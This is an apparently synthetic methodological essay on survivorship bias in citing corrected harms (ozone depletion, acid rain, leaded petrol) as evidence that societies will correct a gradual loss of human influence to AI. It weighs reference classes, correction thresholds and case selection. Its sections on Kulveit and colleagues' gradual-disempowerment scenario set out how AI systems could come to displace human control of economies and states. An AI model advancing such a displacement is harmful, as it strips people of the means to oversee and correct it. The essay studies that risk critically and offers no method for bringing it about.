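# Survivorship Bias in Citing Corrected Harms as Evidence of Societal Resilience

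## The argument from corrected harms and the selection problem in it

Some researchers fear that people will slowly lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over human work. One reply is that societies have corrected slow harms before, such as acid rain, ozone depletion and leaded petrol, so they will probably cope with this one too. This argument is open to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some selection. People who list corrected harms start from the successes. Their lists leave out harms that nobody fixed and harms that nobody noticed, so readers cannot tell how many of those there were.

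Here, a slow harm is damage that builds up over years or decades with no single event that forces a response. A correction is a halt or reversal of such a harm that meets a threshold and a deadline set in advance. The argument from corrected harms is that societies have corrected many slow harms, and a loss of influence to AI would be a slow harm, so societies will probably correct it. The first premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow without a base rate, which is the share of all comparable harms that societies have corrected.

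### The success stories

Hannah Ritchie, deputy editor of the data website Our World in Data, described how countries reduced acid rain in *The World Solved Acid Rain. We Can Also Solve Climate Change* (Scientific American, January 2024). Sulphur dioxide from burning coal made rain acidic, and the rain stripped forests, leached soils and polluted lakes. The gas also crossed borders, from Britain to Scandinavia and from the United States to Canada, so no country could solve the problem alone and each had a reason to wait for the others. Countries still signed agreements, set emission limits for power plants and burned less coal. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 84 percent in Europe and 90 percent in the United States. Ritchie also cites the ozone layer. Emissions of the chemicals that damaged it fell by more than 99 percent after countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

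She draws three lessons for climate change: affordable technology matters a lot, early agreements are too weak but tighten over time, and a leader's own stance matters more than the leader's party. She concludes only that past successes show hopes of fast change are not unrealistic, and she says openly that climate change will be harder. Her acid rain figures cover Europe and the United States, although her title refers to the world, and they measure emissions rather than the health of lakes and forests. Whether they show that the harm was corrected depends on the threshold one picks.

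In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), the MIT scientist who worked out how the ozone hole forms gives a longer list of "near-misses" that turned into successes, including ozone depletion, Los Angeles smog, leaded petrol and lead paint. Among American children aged one to five, the median blood lead concentration fell by 96 percent between 1976 and 2018.

In her account, two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer by a few percent in a century. American consumers gave up the spray cans, the market for CFCs shrank, and manufacturers began to look for substitutes. Then the British Antarctic Survey found that about half the ozone over Antarctica had already gone. Nobody had predicted this, and the shock helped to bring many countries into the treaty. The discovery weakens ozone as a precedent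 because it was close to the single alarming event that a slow harm lacks.

In Solomon's view, the successes all involved problems that felt personal, that people could perceive, and that had practical solutions. She also warns that success is not guaranteed and that the public has to keep pressing for it.

### The harm that people might not correct

Neither Ritchie nor Solomon was writing about AI. Others would have to extend the argument to the slow harm that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society through many separate, sensible decisions to let machines do what people did before, even if no AI system plots to take control.

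They start by asking why large institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people act deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger part, they argue, is that institutions need people. Labour has earned roughly 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending, so people have wages to spend and firms make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. They cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens, as an existing example of what happens when a government needs its people less.

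If AI does most work better and more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to use it, because those that hold back will lose ground. Ordinary people then lose the leverage that wages, taxes and military service gave them. Losing influence in one area also makes losing it in the next more likely, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the extreme case, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, which the authors think could be effectively irreversible.

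They consider the obvious objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." Their reason concerns coordination more than noticing, since a fix in one area can do damage in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it protects people's purchasing power. But it also gains power over them, because they now depend on the state and the state no longer depends on their taxes. The problem could also be hard to notice, because the economy might grow quickly throughout and people might become richer in absolute terms while their share of decisions shrank.

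Kulveit and colleagues also respond to people who cite the good record of earlier technologies. They argue that this record comes from a time when economies and states could not do without people. This objection is separate from survivorship bias and would hold even if someone had counted every past harm correctly. They argue from incentives, with rentier states as the closest thing to a test, and give no probability for the outcome. They write that intervention is still possible, though nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

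### The expectation that societies react

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the weak point of such scenarios is that the people in them are passive. The scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the risk, and leave out organised conflict and negative feedback, which slows a process down. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun, including hunger strikes and the American screenwriters' bargaining in 2023 for rules on its use. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. Because political systems differ, Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global and permanent loss.

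Jedlička's charge of one-sided feedback is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues devote one section to whether markets, states and culture could keep one another in check, and another to remedies. But Jedlička has found a real gap in their treatment of revolt, which they discuss only briefly. They expect automated surveillance and policing to make it much less effective.

The historical examples support less than they seem to. The Luddites and the Swing rioters resisted, but by Jedlička's own account the direct effect of such episodes was often short-lived, so a count of riots doesn't show how many harms were corrected. There is also a selection effect, because technologies that displaced people quietly are much harder to find in history books than those that provoked machine-breaking. Jedlička notes that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but warns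 that "we should not succumb to survivorship bias", since nothing guarantees the same luck with machines that outthink people.

A better-known case for calm does appeal to past corrections. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI, like electricity or the internet, will spread over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. They respond to the fear that competing firms will cut corners on safety by pointing out that such races have happened before. Their American examples are fire safety in garment factories, food and worker safety in meatpacking, and the steamboat, mining and aviation industries. In each, companies could push the cost of poor safety onto workers or customers, and the race ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost.

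Every industry on that list is a success, as one would expect from a selected list. The cases are also a poor match for slow harms, because a burning factory or an exploding boiler is the kind of event that forces a response. But Narayanan and Kapoor also include a failure, which lists of successes rarely do. They write that market forces fell short with social media and that regulators were slow. They attribute the difference to how easily a harm can be traced to its cause. Investigators can usually link a crash to a faulty product, whereas researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to people.

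The two authors offer no record of corrections for the risks closest to disempowerment, such as concentration of power and democratic backsliding. They call these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also decline to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from history because, they say, there is no useful reference class, or group of past cases from which to take a base rate. Nobody can therefore fairly cite them for the view that societies usually correct slow harms.

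Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, relies more on history. They say that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, was key to reducing past technological harms. They cite computer worms, which software makers learned to contain by improving patching and rewarding people who reported flaws. They concede that the transition was painful and that governments have so far done little to build resilience against AI.

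Others restate the argument as a stronger claim. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) summarises the pair as holding that it is normal for a technology to pass through "an early period of safety chaos before regulations eventually catch up", with meatpacking and coal mining as examples. This is a claim about frequency, and two industries in which regulation caught up cannot establish that it normally does. Thompson then asks what follows if the whole view is wrong.

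### Bombers, and a hundred harms

The standard illustration of survivorship bias dates from the Second World War. In the version in Plus' *Maths minute selection and survivorship bias*, the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University studied bombers that had returned from missions over Europe and found most of the bullet damage on the wings and tail. Abraham Wald, a member of the group, saw that the seemingly obvious remedy of reinforcing those areas was mistaken, because the group had studied only planes that had come back. The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* explains that shells strike more or less at random, so if few returning planes have damaged engines, the planes with damaged engines must be the ones that crashed.

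The legend has spread on the internet independently of the technical work behind it, but that work is real. *Gone with the Planes* (2022) reports that Wald's study of how to estimate a plane's vulnerability from the damage to surviving planes was at first classified, and that the Center for Naval Analyses later reprinted it.

A simplified form of the reasoning fits in a line. Take planes that each receive one hit, and let *a* be the engines' share of the surface and *s* their share of the holes in the planes that return. If shells land at random, then

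*s* / *a* = (chance of returning after an engine hit) / (average chance of returning after any hit).

Suppose that engines make up 20 percent of a plane's surface but have only 5 percent of the holes in returning planes. A plane hit in the engine is then a quarter as likely to return as the average plane with a hit. An analyst can learn this from the missing holes because an air force knows how many planes took off and can make a reasonable assumption about where shells land. Nobody keeps a comparable record of all the slow harms that have begun.

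The bias also turns up in ordinary advice. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of someone who recommends borrowing for college by pointing to graduates' salaries, but forgets those who borrowed and never graduated.

The same reasoning applies to harms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world has produced 100 slow harms. People noticed 60 of them, and societies corrected 30 of those 60. A writer then lists 20 celebrated corrections.

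| Group | Harms | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The celebrated list | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Harms that people noticed | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| All slow harms | 100 | 30 | 30% |

All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 50 percent figure applies to a harm that people have already noticed, if nothing else is known about it. The 30 percent figure applies to a harm that is just beginning and may or may not be noticed. The 100 percent figure results from the writer's rule for choosing cases.

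The list would look the same if societies had corrected a far smaller share of harms. If they had corrected only 20 out of 1,000, a writer could still fill the page with 20 successes, although the true rate would be 2 percent. A list that includes only successes is about equally likely whatever the correction rate, as long as there are enough successes to fill it. A reader who was unsure whether societies correct 30 percent or 90 percent of slow harms should therefore be just as unsure after reading it. The list does show that at least 20 harms were corrected, and a longer list would raise that minimum. But the rate can't be calculated without the total number of harms, which even a longer list would not provide.

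Survivorship bias removes a reason to believe that societies correct most harms, but it is not evidence that the rate of correction is low. The list in the example omits 70 uncorrected harms, but it also omits ten corrections that nobody celebrated, and a real tally might contain many more of these.

Some of the missing cases are easy to find. Ritchie hopes the acid rain story will help to solve climate change, a harm that people noticed decades ago and have not yet corrected. Climate change would belong in the denominator of any correction rate for noticed harms, but her article presents it as the next candidate for success.

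### Possible, explicable, likely

A success story can support the claim that correction is possible, that it works by a certain mechanism, or that it is likely. These claims differ greatly in strength, and selection weakens some more than others.

One genuine case is enough to show that something is possible. The fall in sulphur emissions refutes the claim that countries can never cooperate against cross-border pollution, even though Ritchie chose the case because it went well. This is most of what she set out to show, since she is arguing against the feeling that nothing can be done. But the success with acid rain doesn't show that we can correct harms that differ from it in the respects that mattered. On AI, the possibility of success is hardly in dispute, since Kulveit and colleagues themselves think it is not too late to act.

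Claims about how harms get corrected are more vulnerable to selection bias. A close history of one case can show much about how one event led to another, as Solomon's account of the spray cans does. But she also proposes that problems get solved when they are personal, perceptible and practical to fix, and that claim cannot be tested on successes alone.

In the example of 60 noticed harms, 30 corrected and 30 not, suppose that 27 of the corrected ones had all three features. If 27 of the uncorrected harms also had them, the features made no difference, because societies corrected half of the harms with them (27 of 54) and half of those without (3 of 6). If only three of the uncorrected harms had them, the features look very powerful, with a correction rate of 90 percent where they were present and 10 percent where they were absent. Someone who studies only the corrected harms sees 27 out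 of 30 in both cases. Perceptibility is a further problem because people are more likely to notice and remember a harm they can see. A list of remembered harms would therefore be full of visible ones even if visibility had done nothing to get them fixed.

The remedy is to compare successes with failures, and some of these authors begin to do so. Solomon contrasts the makers of CFCs with fossil fuel companies. Perhaps 15 firms worldwide produced CFCs, the gases never made up more than 2 percent of DuPont's business, and the same firms expected to sell the substitutes. A company that owns large coal reserves has no such prospect. This contrast gives some support to the idea that corrections come more easily when the producers of a harm can profit from the substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly contrast transport with social media. Ritchie plausibly suggests that countries would have refused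 to fit sulphur scrubbers if they had been very expensive, but she names no case in which a high price stopped a correction. These few contrasts are far better than none, but they are thin evidence for a general rule.

If Solomon's conditions do matter, they don't clearly justify optimism about AI. Losing a job is personal enough, but a loss of influence would be hard to perceive while incomes were rising, and Kulveit and colleagues say practical remedies are lacking.

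The selection problem weakens claims about likelihood most, because likelihood here is the ratio of corrected harms to all harms, and a list of successes supplies only part of the numerator. The argument from corrected harms depends on such a claim, since it concludes that societies will *probably* correct a loss of influence to AI. Defending that conclusion requires finding the harms that stayed uncorrected, allowing for those that nobody noticed, and deciding which past harms are similar enough to a loss of influence to count.

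## Deciding what counts as a slow harm, a correction and a fair comparison

Two people can count the same past harms honestly and still report very different rates of correction. They may disagree about whether to date a harm from the first damage or the first treaty, whether it is corrected once governments ban its cause or only when the damage has gone, and which harms resemble a loss of influence to AI. Anyone who settles these points after seeing the results can push the rate up or down, perhaps without noticing, so researchers have to settle them before counting.

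### When a harm starts

An analyst can date a harm from the first damage, from the first credible warning, or from when most experts and governments agreed there was a problem. For ozone depletion, these dates span almost thirty years. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) asked when scientists could first have detected the damage if they had had today's satellites in 1950. They used 16 runs of a climate model, each with slightly different starting conditions, to separate the effect of human chemicals from natural variation. The damage would have been detectable in 1957, high above the tropics. The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, a solvent used in industry for decades before CFCs became common.

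Chemists published their warning about CFCs in 1974, British scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The world took 30, 13 or two years to reach a treaty, depending on when the count starts. The date of first damage also depends on where ozone is measured. Guan and colleagues put it at 1976 in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica, but natural variation would have hidden the loss in the total amount of ozone overhead throughout the 1950s.

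The first warnings about leaded petrol came almost as soon as the damage began. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* dates the use of lead in petrol from the 1920s. According to Kannampilly (2021), in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, doctors first warned of its toxic effects nearly a century before the last country stopped using it. Yet Rob De Jong of the UN Environment Programme said that people may not have known at the time that it was a mistake. Both accounts can be true if some doctors knew of the danger but most drivers didn't. An analyst who dates harms from warnings therefore has to specify whose warnings to use.

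The choice of starting point changes the correction rate as well as the delay. In the invented world described earlier, people noticed 60 of the 100 slow harms and corrected 30. Suppose broad agreement formed about only 40 of them, including all 30 that people corrected. The correction rate is then 30 percent from first damage, 50 percent from first notice and 75 percent from broad agreement. Later starting points give higher rates because they exclude more of the uncorrected harms.

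A fair comparison tracks past harms from the stage the new one has reached. Researchers have published warnings about a gradual loss of influence to AI, but experts do not broadly agree that it will happen, so the closest match is a past harm at the time of its first serious warning. Some warnings are false alarms, however, and including them would credit societies with correcting problems that never existed. An analyst can avoid this by keeping only warnings that later evidence confirmed. The resulting rate measures how often societies correct real harms that somebody has warned about, but it cannot be used to judge whether the warning about AI is right.

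### What counts as a correction

Governments can pass a law against a harm, exposure to it can fall, and whatever it damaged can recover, usually in that order and often decades apart. The table scores ozone depletion, acid rain and leaded petrol on each of these three steps as of late 2026. The middle column requires emissions or exposure to have fallen by at least 80 percent.

| Harm | Binding limits on the main cause | Emissions or exposure down by 80 percent | Damage undone |
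|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Yes, worldwide | Yes | No |
| Acid rain | Yes, in Europe and North America | Yes, in Europe and the United States | No, only in part |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, worldwide | Yes | No, for people already exposed |

Ozone depletion easily counts as corrected if the test is law or emissions. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. But the ozone itself has not recovered. According to Scientific American's *Whatever happened to the ozone hole, acid rain and DDT?*, current forecasts have ozone returning to 1980 levels in 2040 over the tropics and middle latitudes, about 2045 over the Arctic and the mid-2060s over Antarctica. Guan and colleagues found clear recovery in the upper stratosphere but no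 statistically significant recovery in the global average for the lower stratosphere.

Acid rain also passes on emissions in the places where it became famous. Scientific American cites Environmental Protection Agency figures showing that American sulphur dioxide emissions are down 95 percent, slightly more than the fall Ritchie gave. But the sulphate deposited by American rain and snow fell by "more than 70 percent" between 1989–1991 and 2020–2022. That would pass a threshold of 70 percent but might miss one of 80, so an analyst who measures deposition may reach a different verdict from one who measures emissions. The pollutants are also a growing concern in India, where coal power is generally increasing.

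Recovery from acid rain is slower still. *Recovery of acidified surface waters in response to reduced atmospheric pollution* (Jones, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 British lakes and streams monitored since 1988. The water has become much less acidic, and plant and animal communities have changed at most sites, mainly through some species replacing others, with little increase in the number of species. Nitrogen and climate change may also be moving these communities away from their state before acidification, in which case some lakes may recover chemically without ever regaining their earlier plant and animal life.

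Algeria used up the last supplies of leaded petrol in 2021, and American children's blood lead has fallen by 96 percent, well past the threshold. Children born today escape most of the harm. But lead impairs children's brain development, and a ban does not help adults who breathed lead as children.

A writer could therefore report a correction rate of either 100 percent or zero for the same three harms. Recovery is a hard standard, but it can be met. The number of known bald eagle nesting pairs in the United States rose from 417 in 1963 to more than 70,000 after the government banned DDT, an insecticide that had thinned their eggshells.

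A correction is a halt or reversal of the harm, so a law alone does not qualify. For pollution, the main score should be a measured fall in exposure, with recovery as a stricter variant, because natural processes often repair the damage once exposure falls. For example, sunlight makes new ozone once chlorine leaves the stratosphere. But if people lost most of their say over the economy and the state, stopping the loss would leave them powerless unless someone gave power back or they took it. For harms of that kind, a halt at a low level should count as a failure, and the main score should be recovery to some stated fraction of the earlier level.

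Thresholds should also be set independently of the success story being judged. European countries already use such a threshold for air pollution. This is the critical load, the highest rate at which pollutants can settle on an ecosystem before they are likely to damage it. *CCE Status Report 2026* (Geupel, Plha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a centre at the German Environment Agency collects these limits and maps the places where pollution exceeds them. A percentage cut in emissions can look impressive only because emissions started very high, whereas a critical load depends on what the ecosystem can tolerate.

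### Place, deadline and bad years

A researcher could count leaded petrol as one worldwide harm or as nearly 200 national ones. Counting by country would add enough successes to outnumber dozens of failures. The Montreal Protocol could likewise count as one correction or, because it covers about 100 substances, as a hundred. The safest rule is to count one case for each cause and each body able to act on it, and to treat cases that share a treaty or campaign as a single cluster.

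The choice of deadline can change whether a harm counts as corrected. If a correction has to come within 50 years of the first warning, ozone depletion qualifies on law and emissions, because the warning came in 1974 and the treaty followed 13 years later. Leaded petrol doesn't qualify worldwide, because the last country took almost a century to phase it out. Acid rain might qualify, depending on which early observation of acidic rain counts as the first warning.

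For AI, the deadline should depend on how long people would still be able to act. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of that ability could become effectively irreversible. If that happened 30 years from now, a correction as slow as that of leaded petrol would come long after it could help, so we should classify it as a failure in any count meant to inform us about AI.

No single year should decide the matter either. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the director of Europe's atmosphere monitoring service took its small size as a sign of "steady year-on-year progress". A year later NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, ranked the new hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring,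 with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. Its scientists attributed the hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. They still expect recovery later this century, and estimate that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Using an average over ten years or so would keep people from declaring success too early because of the 2025 hole, or mistaking the 2026 hole for a relapse.

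### Partial, displaced and relapsed corrections

Many corrections are incomplete. An international treaty now bans DDT for every use except the control of malaria. One analyst might call that a partial correction and another a complete one with a sensible exception. Scoring it as a fraction, such as "0.7 of a correction", looks precise but hides this judgement. It is better to give two correction rates, one that counts partial corrections as failures and one that counts them as successes, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the partial ones.

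In other cases the remedy creates a new harm. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer. But HFCs are very powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which scientists expect to avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. An honest count would list ozone depletion as a success and warming from HFCs as a separate, unfinished case. Leaving out the second case would give societies credit for replacing one harm with another. The state income that Kulveit and colleagues discuss would raise the same problem.

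The HFC case also shows why atmospheric measurements are better evidence than countries' own reports. At their November meeting, the treaty's members discussed a persistent gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amounts that scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. They asked for more research and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

A correction can also weaken after people have stopped worrying about the harm. The Montreal Protocol exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because experts expected only about 0.5 percent to leak and production to shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) summarises a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent now leaks. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's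 recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073.

That date is hard to reconcile with the forecast of 2040 for the same latitudes. The study probably tracks the chlorine left in the stratosphere, which will take longer than the ozone to return to its 1980 level, so any claim of a return to 1980 levels should specify what is being measured. The forecasts may also change soon, since the full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due at the end of the year. A seven-year delay, though not a relapse, is a reason to wait until a correction has held for a stated period, such as 20 years, before calling it lasting.

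### The reference class problem

People who accept the same scoring rules still have to choose a reference class, the group of past cases whose rate they will apply to AI. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that any event belongs to many classes and that its probability can change with the class one puts it in. For example, an insurer assessing a man of fifty who smokes and runs marathons will find one death rate for men of fifty, another for smokers and a third for marathon runners, and all three are correct.

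Philosophers had usually treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. Hájek argues that versions of the rival theories, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, have the same problem. In his view, the theories that avoid it do so by not adequately explaining why probabilities should guide decisions.

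Hájek's own answer is that asking for the man's probability of dying is an incomplete question, because every probability is relative to some condition. The man has one probability of death given that he smokes and another given that he runs. Similarly, for harms we can write P(corrected | environmental harm) and P(corrected | loss of political power), but there is no unconditional P(corrected). This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because the insurer still has to pick a figure for the premium.

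The traditional advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. This works well for insurers, who have millions of records, but records of harms run out quickly as the class narrows. Imagine 200 slow harms, of which societies corrected 120, or 60 percent. Forty of the 200 enriched a powerful industry, and societies corrected 16 of those, or 40 percent. Ten of the 40 also weakened the people who might have stopped them, and societies corrected two of those, or 20 percent. None of the ten was worldwide, so narrowing the class to worldwide harms would leave no cases.

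A loss of influence to AI might have all these features, so the class that matches it best has no members. The next best has ten, and rescoring one of them would move the rate by ten percentage points. In the class of 200, rescoring one harm moves the rate by only half a point, but most of those harms are not much like the AI case. Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle how far to narrow the class, because people can disagree about when statistics are good enough. It also doesn't settle which class to use when two narrow classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap.

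*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. A bank with a million borrowers can check whether its groupings predict well overall, but humanity will go through the transition to advanced AI only once.

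Each side can therefore choose a class that suits it without saying anything false. An optimist can group disempowerment with ozone depletion and acid rain, as a side effect of a new technology that experts spotted early. A pessimist can group it with the colonial settlement of North America and Australia, as the displacement of one group by a more capable one that doesn't need its labour. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar choice when they point to rentier states. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful class for AI catastrophe, so they avoid picking a convenient one, but they also can't use history as a reason for optimism about that risk.

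### Candidate classes for a loss of influence

Without a neutral rule, an analyst can still use four tests to justify preferring one class to another. A class is more useful if someone can list all its cases, because otherwise survivorship bias returns. It is closer to disempowerment if the harm weakens the people who would correct it, and if outsiders could not come to the rescue, since a worldwide loss of human influence would leave no unaffected country to help. It also needs enough separate cases for a meaningful rate. The table gives a rough judgement of five candidates.

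| Class | Can someone list all cases? | Does the harm weaken those who would correct it? | Could outsiders help? | Are there enough cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harms | Only those people noticed | Rarely | Often | Yes |
| Harmful products | For some types, such as licensed medicines | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of political power | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dispossession of peoples | No | Severely | Sometimes | Many, but closely linked |
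| Societal collapse | No | Usually | Sometimes | Few |

Writers cite environmental harms partly because they are numerous and well documented. But they are a poor match on the most important point, which is whether the harm weakens people's ability to correct it. A thinner ozone layer did not take away anybody's vote or make diplomats less able to negotiate. Outside help was also common. UNEP began its campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, when the United States, China and India had already given it up, and worked on the countries that remained. The Montreal Protocol has a fund that helps developing countries comply, and in November 2026 its members agreed on a package of $695 million for 2027 to 2029. A high correction rate for such harms would be weak evidence about a harm that simultaneously weakened everyone's ability to respond.

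Some harmful products are easier to sample fairly than pollution. Regulators keep registers of licensed medicines, so an analyst can start from every medicine approved in a given year, before anyone knew which would prove dangerous. Harmful products such as asbestos, cigarettes and dangerous medicines sometimes enrich companies that then lobby against regulation, a mild version of the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the victims mostly keep their votes and their right to sue, and a regulator in one country can act on evidence from another.

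A loss of political power fits much better. A ruler who takes over the courts and the press and then rigs elections takes away the means citizens would use to remove him. Political scientists have also recorded the state of democracy in nearly every country year by year, so a full count is possible. The main mismatch is that democracies abroad can shelter exiles, impose sanctions or show that another system works. That help would disappear if AI displaced people everywhere, though some of it would remain if countries took different paths, as Jedlička expects. The mechanism also differs, because would-be autocrats still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and AI might free them from that need.

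The dispossession of indigenous peoples is perhaps the closest match in mechanism. Settlers often wanted the land more than the labour of those who lived on it, so the inhabitants could not bargain by withholding work. However, the record is poor because some peoples vanished before anyone wrote about them. A hundred peoples who lost their land to one empire also provide far less evidence than a hundred independent cases, since a single change of policy in the capital could have altered many of the outcomes. The outcomes are also hard to score, because governments have sometimes returned land or paid compensation generations later, which might count as a partial correction or a failure, depending on the deadline.

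Evidence about societal collapse covers the most extreme outcomes, but archaeologists know most about the societies that left ruins or writing, and they disagree about what counts as a collapse. This evidence is easier to use as a warning about missing cases than as a basis for estimating how often societies collapse.

Loss of political power is the best comparison on these tests, but that is a judgement about similarity. A critic who cares most about mechanism could reasonably prefer dispossession.

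### Reporting several classes

An analyst should therefore name several classes before counting, state which one seems closest and why, and publish the rate for each with its number of cases. Three starting points, three definitions of correction and five classes yield 45 different rates, so an analyst who calculates them all and publishes only one can support almost any view. Naming a main combination and a few alternatives in advance removes that freedom, and readers can see how far the answer depends on choices they might reject.

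Critics can object that this produces a range too wide to use. If, hypothetically, the correction rate were 70 percent for environmental harms and 10 percent for dispossession, the analyst could conclude only that society will probably cope or probably won't. The analyst also chooses which classes to include, and can widen the range at will by adding an unusual one. The four tests limit this freedom, since the inclusion of each class has to be justified, but they don't remove it.

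Whether the width matters depends on the decision. Suppose that the danger is real, that an uncorrected loss of influence would cost society 20 units, and that some precaution would halve the chance of it. If *p* is the chance that society would correct the harm without the precaution, the precaution saves on average

½ × (1 − *p*) × 20 = 10 × (1 − *p*) units.

If the precaution costs one unit, it is worth taking whenever *p* is below 90 percent. Every rate between 10 and 70 percent then supports the same decision, so nobody needs to settle which class is right. If it costs five units, it is worth taking only when *p* is below 50 percent. The range includes rates on both sides of that threshold, so it doesn't settle the decision, and the objection is correct. But people would still have to argue about which past harms most resemble a loss of influence to AI, and using a single rate from a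 favourite class would only hide that disagreement.

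## Listing harms without looking at how they turned out

After defining harm and correction, an analyst has to list the cases to study. Statisticians call this list a sampling frame, and ideally they fix it before anyone knows how the cases turned out. It is too late to do that for the slow harms of the twentieth century, but an analyst can look for lists that people made at the time, or select cases by a rule that doesn't depend on whether the harm was corrected.

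### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades. In *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, Geddes (1990) took three well-known arguments based on cases picked by outcome and tested each on a wider set of cases.

Geddes tested the claim that governments speed up economic growth by repressing trade unions. Supporters of the claim had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast and kept workers under control, but many countries that stayed poor had also repressed workers. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions that strike fairly often) to 4 (banned or state-run unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Across the full set, repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth,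 and countries that repressed more grew slightly more slowly.

She also tried the countries of East Asia, a sample few people would think was picked by outcome. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in that sample. But East Asian economies grew by 5.2 percent a year on average, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region came close to choosing the fast growers. Lists of harms carry the same risk. Someone who studies acid rain in Europe and North America because the records are good there has also chosen places that cut their emissions and left out India, where the pollution is a growing concern.

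Another of Geddes's examples is an account of a society correcting a slow harm. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's history that inflation tends to cure itself, because rival groups eventually see that they are chasing empty gains and politicians come to understand the problem. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 84 percent in 1955 to 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned the lesson. She attributed the two years of low inflation to the policies of one conservative government. Anyone who lists corrected harms in a good year can likewise mistake a temporary improvement for a lasting one.

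The sociologist Theda Skocpol traced the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to a chain of causes that began with military threats from abroad. In nine Latin American countries that met the other conditions in Skocpol's account, such as self-governing peasant villages, Geddes found eight defeats in war that brought invasion or loss of territory. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes admits that she did not choose the countries at random and that her measure of threat is crude, so her test casts doubt on Skocpol's claim without refuting it.

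Geddes still sees studies of successes as a useful source of ideas about causes, which researchers can then test on other cases. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in qualitative research, explains why the problem should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise. It also describes a debate that at times stalled over disagreements about the dependent variable, the outcome a study sets out to explain. The choice of outcome matters just as much when studying slow harms.

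### The same harms as successes and as failures

For Earth Day in 2022, the Associated Press asked more than 25 environmental scientists and policy experts for their top stories of environmental problems the world had fixed. According to the agency's report in The Independent, *Cleaner Earth* (2022), the most common answers were the ozone layer, cleaner air and water, cheap solar and wind power, and the recovery of endangered species.

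The question excluded failures. One of the four answers, cheap solar power, is a remedy for climate change, which continues, so it is not a corrected harm. The species figures also have a selection problem. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had taken 96 species off the endangered list, 65 of them because they had recovered. Those 65 are 68 percent of the species taken off the list, but a true recovery rate would also include the species still on it.

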